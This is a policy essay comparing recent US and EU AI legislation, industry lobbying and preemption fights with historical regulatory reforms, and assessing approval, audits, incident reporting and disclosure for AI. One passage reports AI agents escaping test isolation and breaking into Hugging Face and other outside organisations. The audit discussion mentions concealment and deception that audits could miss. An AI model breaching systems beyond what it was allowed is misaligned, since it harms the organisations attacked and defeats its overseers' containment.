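In August legislators removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury from the bill, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. They also changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Developers would still have to hire outside auditors, but they could ignore the auditors' recommendations. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this".

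OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the federal government should regulate AI, and the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a developer could not have avoided it by moving its offices out of the state. Google and Meta also objected. Elon Musk, owner of the developer xAI, cautiously supported the bill, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

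Some opponents had no company to protect. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued in a letter that the bill concentrated on speculative catastrophes and neglected harms that AI was already causing (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions. He also thought it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it ignored smaller, specialised models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Size is a crude measure of danger, but a year later Newsom signed a law that also covered only very large models, so this objection cannot fully explain the veto.

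### The narrower laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice, which they published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law relies mainly on disclosure. A developer must publish its safety plan and follow it, but the law does not set a standard for the plan. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote.

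New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

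| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty to take reasonable care | Company must publish it and follow it | Company must publish it and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
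| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million in SB 1047 to $1 million in the later laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI did not and asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's.

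Illinois has gone further on audits. Its SB 315 requires annual independent ones from 2028.

### Who pays after a catastrophe

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed more sharply over another Illinois bill, SB 3444. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land. The bill would shield a developer from liability for events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, provided the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI supported it, according to an April Wired report cited in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026).

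Suppose a developer carelessly skips a cheap safety test, and a terrorist then uses its model to poison 100 people. The victims could sue the developer under ordinary negligence law and argue that a careful company would have run the test. SB 3444 would require them to prove recklessness, which usually means that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Negligence law already allows for the fact that developers cannot foresee every misuse of a general-purpose product, because it requires only reasonable care.

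Under SB 3444, publishing the required reports would have made a company harder to sue. By contrast, Anthropic's 2024 proposal would have had courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it had been careful, so a poor plan would have made the company easier to sue.

### The contest over preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. When Congress preempts state laws, it normally replaces them with national ones, as it did with food labels in 1990, but this clause offered no replacement. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that the clause also went further than many companies had asked. OpenAI had requested preemption and a "purely voluntary" national framework. Google and Meta had also requested preemption, but Anthropic had not.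 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year ban, though the company belonged to TechNet, a trade group that had suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the clause, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then tried to achieve something similar by executive order. On 11 December he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

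Although an executive order cannot repeal a state law, lawsuits can lead a state to reconsider one. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law had lost important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, since Colorado's governor had doubted the original Act since he signed it.

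In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years and required the leading developers to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Cigarette companies had gained more from a similar bargain in 1965, when they got preemption in return for a mild warning label. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

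Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, under which a national law would override only weaker state laws. If Congress required an audit every two years, for example, Illinois could keep requiring one every year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

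A floor would not give companies the single set of rules they want. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued on 1 December that states might define AI products differently and that the resulting costs would hurt small firms most. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said states had acted because Congress had not. He objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

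Schruers's association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. The association assumes that companies would adopt AI faster, and about $561 billion of the total is the extra tax revenue it expects as a result (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The plastics industry's warning about vinyl chloride also depended on one large assumption.

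### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025 the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI and argues that a patchwork of state laws would help China. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

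By September, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The centre, which campaigns for limits on election spending, describes this as an effort to drown out ordinary voters. But the total includes money from both Anthropic and its opponents, so it does not measure support for any one policy.

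Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Some of the advertisements against him attacked his past work at the data company Palantir, not his AI bill. Public First Action spent money to support him. Attacks like these can influence other legislators whoever wins, because they show that sponsoring an AI bill might make a legislator a target.

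In November Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The industry's money went to candidates of both parties, so this does not show that it was wasted. The poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their local effects.

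### Lobbying and delay in Europe

Companies began lobbying over the European Union's AI Act years before it passed in 2024. Google asked for an exemption for open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, arguing that such software was important to innovation. Yew and Judge count the exemption in the final Act as a lobbying success, though the exemption does not cover systems that the Act treats as high-risk. The French developer Mistral lobbied for lighter rules on models like its own, with help from Cédric O, a co-founder and former minister. In 2023, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with the industry, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite.

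More than 160 executives signed an open letter warning of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) lists Siemens, Carrefour, Renault and Airbus among the signatories' companies. These firms mostly use AI in other lines of business, so opposition extended well beyond frontier developers.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, dozens of European executives asked for a two-year pause. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The companies had a practical argument for delay, because the technical standards that would tell them how to comply were late. The delay helped firms that build or use high-risk systems more than it helped frontier developers, whose main duties under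 the Act are separate and began in August 2025.

### After the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. Both companies had published safety frameworks long before these incidents.

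On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. This was a change from the voluntary framework it had requested in 2025, but OpenAI had wanted the federal government to take the lead since at least 2024. Three days later Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that developers coordinate the pace of their research. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

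Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. An auditor could give outsiders information they lack now, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Unlike the RAISE Act, it does not let an official fine a company that breaks its promises.

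Congress has gone further since the election, though only in proposals. Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to investigate AI failures and help write bills. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to handle national and international risks and leave states room to regulate how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

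### Sincere support, or a way to shape the rules?

Wei and colleagues heard several explanations from experts for why companies support regulation. One expert thought some companies wanted to protect public safety. A former congressional staffer thought large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to adopt the same practices. Few of the experts believed that companies were using regulation to keep out new competitors, and one said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars.

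*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a harsher view. The researchers searched news coverage of major AI events for known methods of corporate influence and identified 27 patterns. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports can show that companies used a tactic, but they are weaker evidence that the tactic changed a law or harmed the public. Carpenter and Moss would require evidence of those effects before calling it capture.

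A company's support for a rule is poor evidence of its motives when the rule would burden it little. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its own framework was a reasonable burden, so a law requiring every developer to have one would add little to its obligations and would bind any rival that had none. Its willingness to share liability for catastrophes is better evidence of sincerity, because that liability could be very expensive. But it also resisted letting officials judge its safety plan before anything went wrong, and that power would have limited its freedom most.

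OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its public support for regulation. Before the Hugging Face attack, it opposed SB 1047, asked for a voluntary national framework and backed a limit on its liability. The attack may have changed its executives' minds, but it also led to investigations in Washington, which gave OpenAI a reason to seek national rules while it could still influence them. Its response to Trahan's revised bill will test its new position, because the bill would impose mandatory national duties without shielding companies from stricter state laws.

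## What ended resistance in each industry

Few of these industries stopped resisting altogether. Most lost the argument over whether to have a law, then kept arguing over its wording, enforcement and budget. The table compares thirteen reforms, one of which, the inspection of American steamboats, is much older than the rest. For each reform, the table gives the number of years from the event in brackets to the law or programme.

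| Reform | Trigger | Earlier draft? | Decisive evidence | Did the industry split? | What companies won in the text | Years from documented harm | Later weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1852 | Boiler explosions | Yes | Government inquiries | Yes, east against west | Explosions no longer presumed negligent | 28 (*Aetna*, 1824) | None; strengthened in 1871 |
| Meat, 1906 | A novel and an official inquiry | No; an 1891 law covered exports | Reynolds and Neill's inspection | No clear split | No fee, no dates on cans | 27 (European bans, 1879) | Court ended closures over Salmonella, 2001 |
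| Aviation, 1926 | Airlines' need for passengers and insurance | Yes | None needed | Partly | A duty to promote flying | Not comparable | Crash reports withheld until 1934 |
| Securities, 1933–34 | Crash and Pecora hearings | State laws offered a model | Banks' own files | Only later, inside the Exchange | Exchanges policed their members first | 4 (crash, 1929) | SEC long deferred to exchanges |
| Medicines, 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Yes, from 1933 | FDA's tracing of the deaths | No clear split | Advertising stayed with the FTC | 1 (deaths, 1937) | None; strengthened in 1962 |
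| Medicines, 1962 | Thalidomide | Yes, from 1961 | Foreign doctors' reports | No clear split | No limits on patents | 1 (birth defects, 1961) | Review deadlines from 1992 |
| Nuclear power, 1979 | Three Mile Island | No | Accident inquiry | No; all joined | Secret grades | Under 1, but voluntary (accident, 1979) | None clear |
| Chemicals, 1989 | Bhopal | Canadian programme | Compulsory emissions reports | Yes; many stayed out | Self-assessment | 5, but voluntary (Bhopal, 1984) | None; audits added in 2005 |
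| Airbags, 1991 | Insurers' lawsuit and long campaign | Yes, from 1970 | Crash data | Yes; Chrysler advertised airbags | Time, until the 1998 models | 26 (Nader's book, 1965) | None; test corrected later |
| Auditing, 2002 | Enron and WorldCom | Yes, SEC plan of 2000 | WorldCom's internal auditors | Yes, over consulting | Clients still pay auditors | Under 1 (Enron, 2001) | Small companies exempted, board's budget cut |
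| Tobacco, 2009 | Lawsuits and leaks | Yes, from the 1990s | Companies' own files | Yes; Philip Morris in favour | No ban; older products stay | 59 (cancer studies, 1950) | Picture warnings blocked |
| Derivatives, 2010 | Financial crisis | No, only the 1998 inquiry | AIG's collapse | No clear split | Much left to rulemaking | 12 (hedge fund rescue, 1998) | Volcker rule loosened |
| Aircraft certification, 2020 | Two 737 MAX crashes | No | Boeing's own records | One manufacturer | Delegation kept | 2 (first crash, 2018) | Deadline waived, some powers returned |

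Companies won something in the text every time. Later weakening came through exemptions, court rulings, delays and smaller budgets, not outright repeal.

Resistance lasted longest in the cigarette industry, partly because smoking kills people one at a time and decades later, so no single day's news showed the scale of the harm. Regulators could act much faster when they didn't need a new statute. OSHA used its existing powers to cut the exposure limit for vinyl chloride nine months after Goodrich reported its workers' deaths.

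### Do only disasters produce accountability?

Nine of the thirteen reforms followed a disaster, counting the financial crises of 1929 and 2008. Carpenter and Sin write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars commonly believe new regulation follows a crisis, tragedy or scandal. On this view, an outraged public makes legislators act, whereas Stigler thought industries usually obtained regulation for themselves. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) quotes Carpenter and Sin's complaint that the idea that regulation follows crises was so widely held that it remained "virtually unexamined".

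Carpenter and Sin studied the drug law of 1938. Cavers wrote that in the five years before it passed, there was seldom reason to doubt that Congress would pass some new law. The bill's supporters were fighting to prevent a weak one. Without the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, Congress might well have passed a weaker law anyway.

Thalidomide had a lasting effect on enforcement of the 1962 law but less effect on its content, since Kefauver's bill predated the scandal. *New Rules for New Drugs* credits the story of Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug with sustaining drug regulation until the AIDS crisis. This account helps explain why the FDA could be so cautious for so long.

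Some reforms happened without a disaster. Airlines asked for the 1926 law for commercial reasons, and Balleisen and colleagues cite the 1990 programme to reduce acid rain as another example. No single event made Congress require airbags or regulate cigarettes.

Many disasters also change little. Balleisen and colleagues suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may be examples. Congress still loosened the law on swaps two years after Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed.

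Balleisen's 2014 conference talk, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists conditions that make significant change more likely than cosmetic change. One is that officials have already worked on a reform that opponents blocked, as they had before the drug laws and Sarbanes-Oxley. Others are that the harm is severe, the villains and victims are easy to identify, and people believe the same thing could happen to them. These conditions are untested, and the talk lists the Deepwater Horizon oil spill as a case of limited change only with a question mark.

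Balleisen, drawing on the political scientist Thomas Birkland and a co-author, notes that repeated disasters can add pressure and give officials time to improve their ideas. Air traffic control fits this pattern, since Congress created a stronger agency only after two more collisions followed the one over the Grand Canyon. In earlier work on focusing events, Birkland found that organised advocates also mattered. A community of scientists and engineers was ready to propose reforms after earthquakes, but there was much less of one for hurricanes.

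The same shock can have different results even within one industry. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compares American banks with asset managers, which invest other people's money, from 2008 to 2018. Both sectors went through the financial crisis, but the strictness of the new rules varied between them and over time. James attributes this to regulators' ideas about the purpose of financial regulation, combined with concern for their own reputations.

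### Steamboats: three laws in 33 years

In 1824 a boiler explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour. A House bill on boiler safety failed in the rush of other business. After about 60 people died on the *Helen McGregor* in 1830, the Treasury paid researchers in Philadelphia to study why boilers burst, and their experiments included blowing some up in a quarry. A bill of 1832 would have required a pressure test of every boiler at least every three months, but it also failed.

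The Senate passed another bill early in 1838. That April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and the House then acted. The resulting Act required each steamboat to be inspected every year and its boilers every six months, but it did not define a safe boiler or create an agency to enforce the rules.

Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and boat owners paid the inspectors $5 for each inspection. According to Mashaw's *Administration and "The Democracy"* (2008), the commissioner of patents, Edmund Burke, learned ten years later that the judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people they appointed. He also learned that because boats travelled long distances, captains could choose the most lenient inspector on the route, so strict inspectors lost fees. Auditors later faced a similar conflict of interest.

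The 1838 Act also relied on punishment after an explosion. Negligent crew members could face manslaughter charges, and a court would presume negligence if a boiler burst. But juries refused to convict men for ordinary carelessness, and few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) found no measurable effect of the Act on explosions or deaths.

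The Steamboat Act of 1852 set a standard that inspectors could check. It limited boilers' working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Boilermakers had to use iron stamped with its quality, and engineers and pilots needed licences. The government began paying for inspections, so inspectors no longer depended on owners' fees. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system (Stein, 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*).

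The main ideas in the 1852 Act were years old when it passed. An association of engineers had asked in 1844 for engineers to be licensed, and Burke had recommended it in 1848, when Congress was already considering a new law. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* treats the Act as a hasty response to the wreck of the *Henry Clay* near New York City, which killed at least 70 people 33 days before the Act passed. The wreck may have hurried the vote.

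Explosions then became rarer. Langlois and colleagues projected earlier trends on the western rivers forward and found that, from 1853 to 1860, explosions per passenger-mile averaged a little over a third of the projected rate, though the gap had narrowed by 1860. The rate had already fallen by about nine-tenths between 1825 and 1852, as owners adopted better equipment such as pumps that kept water in the boiler while a boat was stopped. These figures support Mashaw's view that the inspectors "almost certainly" reduced accidents, at least for explosions, though a reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books doubts it.

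The 1852 Act still left inspection to local officials, who could enforce the rules unevenly, and it did not effectively control crowding. On 27 April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and was far over its intended capacity, exploded near Memphis. It was carrying more than 2,400 people, mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons, and more than 1,700 probably died.

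In 1871 Congress placed the inspectors under stronger central control, set uniform qualifications for them, and let them limit the number of passengers. It also extended licensing to captains and chief mates. This came six years after the deadliest maritime disaster in American history, which happened in April 1865, when the newspapers were full of Lincoln's assassination. Congress had acted faster in 1852, passing a law only a month after the much smaller wreck of the *Henry Clay*. It already had proposals to use then, and the victims included wealthy New Yorkers.

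### Other causes of reform

Companies have trouble disputing their own files, even when they can dispute outsiders' evidence for decades. Pecora obtained the banks' records by subpoena, and Minnesota obtained the cigarette companies' research through discovery. Laws can also require routine disclosure, as a 1986 law did for toxic emissions after Bhopal. Lawsuits are less dependable, because someone has to pay for years of litigation and the case may settle before the information comes out.

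Insiders can tell investigators which files to look for. They can also notice what outsiders miss, as WorldCom's internal auditors did. But companies can dismiss or sue employees who talk, and many employees keep quiet, as Boeing's representatives apparently did about the simulator test.

Insurers and foreign buyers can pressure a company without a new law. An insurer that pays for injuries has a financial reason to prevent them, so State Farm sued over airbags and the nuclear operators' insurer charged highly rated plants lower premiums. Foreign buyers can refuse a product, but their interests only partly match the public's. European bans helped bring about inspection of American meat exports in 1891, but Americans waited another 15 years for similar protection.

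Differing state laws can make companies prefer a single national law. In a 1985 article, Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that car makers accepted federal limits on exhaust fumes in the 1960s because they feared inconsistent and stricter state rules. State laws create this pressure only if states can enforce them. Louisiana regulated steamboats in 1834, but a federal court refused to apply its rules to a boat travelling between New Orleans and Pittsburgh. Even when companies want a national law, they may get a weak one, as cigarette companies did in 1965.

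A company may also support a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself. A steamboat owner who hired a trained engineer had higher costs than a rival who hired an unqualified one, and a licensing law removed that disadvantage. Langlois and colleagues suggest this as one reason owners supported licensing in 1852, though owners may also have wanted engineers to pay for their own training. When Philip Morris backed FDA regulation, opponents could no longer claim that the whole industry thought it unworkable. The danger, as Philip Morris's rivals pointed out, is that such a law also protects the largest company.

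### What the comparison cannot prove

Balleisen and colleagues studied crises that were typically followed by new regulation, because they wanted to know how rules change, not whether disasters usually change them. The table is similarly biased toward cases where new regulation followed. If new laws followed ten out of 100 serious accidents, someone who studied only those ten laws would find an accident before each one and might wrongly conclude that accidents reliably produce laws.

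A law can also follow a disaster without being caused by it. In Langlois and colleagues' data, at least one steamboat boiler exploded on the western rivers every year from 1825 to 1860, so a law passed in any of those years would have followed a recent explosion, whatever led Congress to pass it.

The causes also overlapped. Leaks, state lawsuits and a divided industry all preceded the tobacco law of 2009, so we cannot tell from this case alone which mattered most. The length of each delay depends on when the count starts. The drug law of 1938 came one year after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, but 27 years after a Supreme Court ruling exposed a major gap in the earlier law.

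## Which lessons carry over to advanced AI

Proposals for governing AI borrow pre-market approval from medicines, independent audits from finance, incident reports from aviation, and compulsory disclosure from tobacco. Each arrangement relied on conditions in its own industry, only some of which hold for AI. *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, says there is "no perfect analogue for AI".

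### An "FDA for AI"

In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky proposes an agency that would make developers prove a frontier model safe before releasing it. The agency could also audit developers, who would have to report problems that appeared after release. She argues that before drugs needed approval, companies that paid for careful tests were at a disadvantage against those that did not, and that AI developers are now in the same position. Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on larger models.

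Approval works for medicines partly because officials know what they are approving. An application covers one drug, at stated doses, for a stated disease, and the pills on sale in ten years will match the ones in the trial. Officials can weigh benefits against harms for a known group of patients.

Unlike a drug approved for a stated disease, a general-purpose model has no single intended use. It may draft a tax return, repair a hospital's software and answer a question about toxins. Its developer may connect it to a web browser or relax a safety filter a week after release. Requiring a new application for every such change would delay harmless improvements and urgent repairs, but if no change required one, the product in use would soon differ from the one the agency approved.

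Requiring approval before sale would also fail to cover dangers that arise inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while working for a customer. Drug law offers a partial answer. Since 1963, companies have had to send the FDA their plans before testing a new drug on people. An AI law could require companies to get permission before running the riskiest experiments.

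Javorsky also lists the FDA's failings. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, though companies had probably made the easiest discoveries first. The cost of approval favours large companies. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although none of the 11 voting members of its advisory committee had said the evidence showed it worked. A congressional investigation found that the agency had collaborated too closely with the manufacturer.

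Full drug-style approval therefore carries over poorly. A narrower, more practical rule would require developers to show that their safeguards against a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, withstood attack by outside testers. The case for approval is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the developer cannot recall copies of the file the way a drug company can recall pills.

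### Audits and what they could miss

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The proposal's eight design principles concern the range of risks, the company as a whole, levels of assurance, access, continuous monitoring, independence, rigour and clear reporting.

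They stress auditing the whole company because an auditor can be right about one product and wrong about the overall danger. A public chatbot may be safe even though a version for one large customer has weaker safeguards or thieves could copy the model from a poorly protected server. Responsible Care's auditors, who certified procedures rather than emissions, probably had a similar problem.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The costs are loose estimates.

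| Level | Length | What auditors see | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system and limited internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between written policy and practice |
| 2 | Months | Safety documents, samples of records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
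| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. If their cost estimate is right, a level 2 audit would cost about 1 per cent of the $100 million in training spending at which SB 1047 would have applied, so expense is a poor reason for a leading developer to refuse one.

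The shortage of standards is a bigger obstacle. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules. AI auditors have few such rules, and if they judged a company only against its own policy, it could pass by promising little. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply the law and industry best practice as well. They also recommend a body like the PCAOB to supervise auditors. At level 3, they would stop developers from paying their own auditors, the arrangement that failed at Enron. Governments could encourage audits by requiring them for AI systems they buy.

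Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, so they could gain from compulsory audits. But they acknowledge that an auditor at level 2 assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. That assumption would have been wrong about Boeing's dealings with the FAA over MCAS.

Legislators would also have to allow time for enough competent auditors to train, or the requirement could backfire, as OSHA's certification rule for power presses did. Illinois's audit requirement does not start until 2028, which gives new audit firms some time to prepare.

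### Incident reports on the aviation model

Pilots report mistakes to NASA in return for protection from penalties, and airlines share safety data because any crash can hurt them all. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system for AI that draws on aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, in which developers would have to report certain harms and users could report voluntarily. They advise starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, because some earlier systems collected so many trivial reports that officials struggled to find the important ones.

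AI companies only partly share the airlines' interest. Brundage and colleagues recount that after a 2008 scandal over contaminated baby formula, Chinese shoppers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade. An AI disaster could damage the whole industry in the same way, but a smaller failure might only send one developer's customers to a rival, which would give that developer a reason to keep quiet about it.

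Compulsory reporting would help less than it might seem. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. Companies also have to notice an incident before they can report it. A pilot who lands on the wrong runway soon knows it, but a developer may never learn that a criminal used its model.

Incident reporting carries over to AI more easily than approval or audits, because nobody has to agree beforehand on how to measure a model's danger. State laws already require developers to report serious incidents. A system closer to aviation's would also cover near misses, such as an agent that gets out of its test environment but does no damage. It would need a body with no power to punish to receive the reports, as NASA does for aviation, and some protection for companies that report promptly and have harmed nobody. Officials would also have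 to act on the reports, which the FAA failed to do before the 2025 collision near Reagan Airport. Reviewing reports can be expensive, and one estimate puts the cost of a federal cybersecurity system at billions of dollars over ten years.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Bommasani and colleagues base much of their argument for disclosure on tobacco and energy. Oil companies treated climate change much as cigarette companies had treated cancer. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, a trade group, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world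 economic growth to a halt".

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outsiders should verify what companies say about their products' risks. This is sensible, but the energy case supports it less well than the tobacco case does. Academic scientists had reached projections similar to Exxon's, so governments did not depend on the company's files. Cutting emissions was also expensive and required many countries to act together, and disclosure would not have changed either of those facts.

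AI developers hold more of the important evidence. Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot see how the company trained it or how an unreleased one behaved in the company's tests. In a 2024 index of openness, developers scored an average of 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing their models' effects in use. But unlike the cigarette companies, which had studied the danger they were hiding, AI developers may not know how dangerous a new model is, and a disclosure law cannot make them reveal what they do not know.

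Independent researchers could supply some of that knowledge, but many developers' terms of service forbid the necessary tests. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith.

Employees can reveal what official disclosures leave out. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not have broken any law. California has narrowed this gap by making developers follow their published plans. Legislators could go further by protecting employees and contractors who report serious danger in good faith. They could also limit agreements like the one that kept Jeffrey Wigand silent about tobacco. Javorsky recounts that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares possibly worth millions of dollars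 unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised in 2024, said it had never enforced the provision and promised to remove it.

American free-speech law, which helped to delay picture warnings on cigarette packs, also limits what a law can require companies to disclose. Courts are more likely to uphold a requirement to publish information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A requirement to publish test results is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than a requirement to publish a company's opinion on the chance of a catastrophe.

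### The case for lighter or later rules

Opponents of early AI rules can point to three technologies, including aviation, that prospered under light or late regulation. People flew aeroplanes for more than 20 years before the Air Commerce Act of 1926. A law written in 1906 would have described machines that no airline ever used. By 1926, officials had learned a good deal about why planes crashed, and the industry wanted their help.

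Biotechnology is an even better example for those who favor light regulation. In 1974 researchers who had learned to splice genes from one organism into another called for a halt to some of their own experiments. The US government issued safety guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as the feared accidents didn't happen. In 1986 the White House decided that existing agencies could regulate the new products, mostly under existing laws. The internet also grew under light rules. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and American companies came to dominate the industry.

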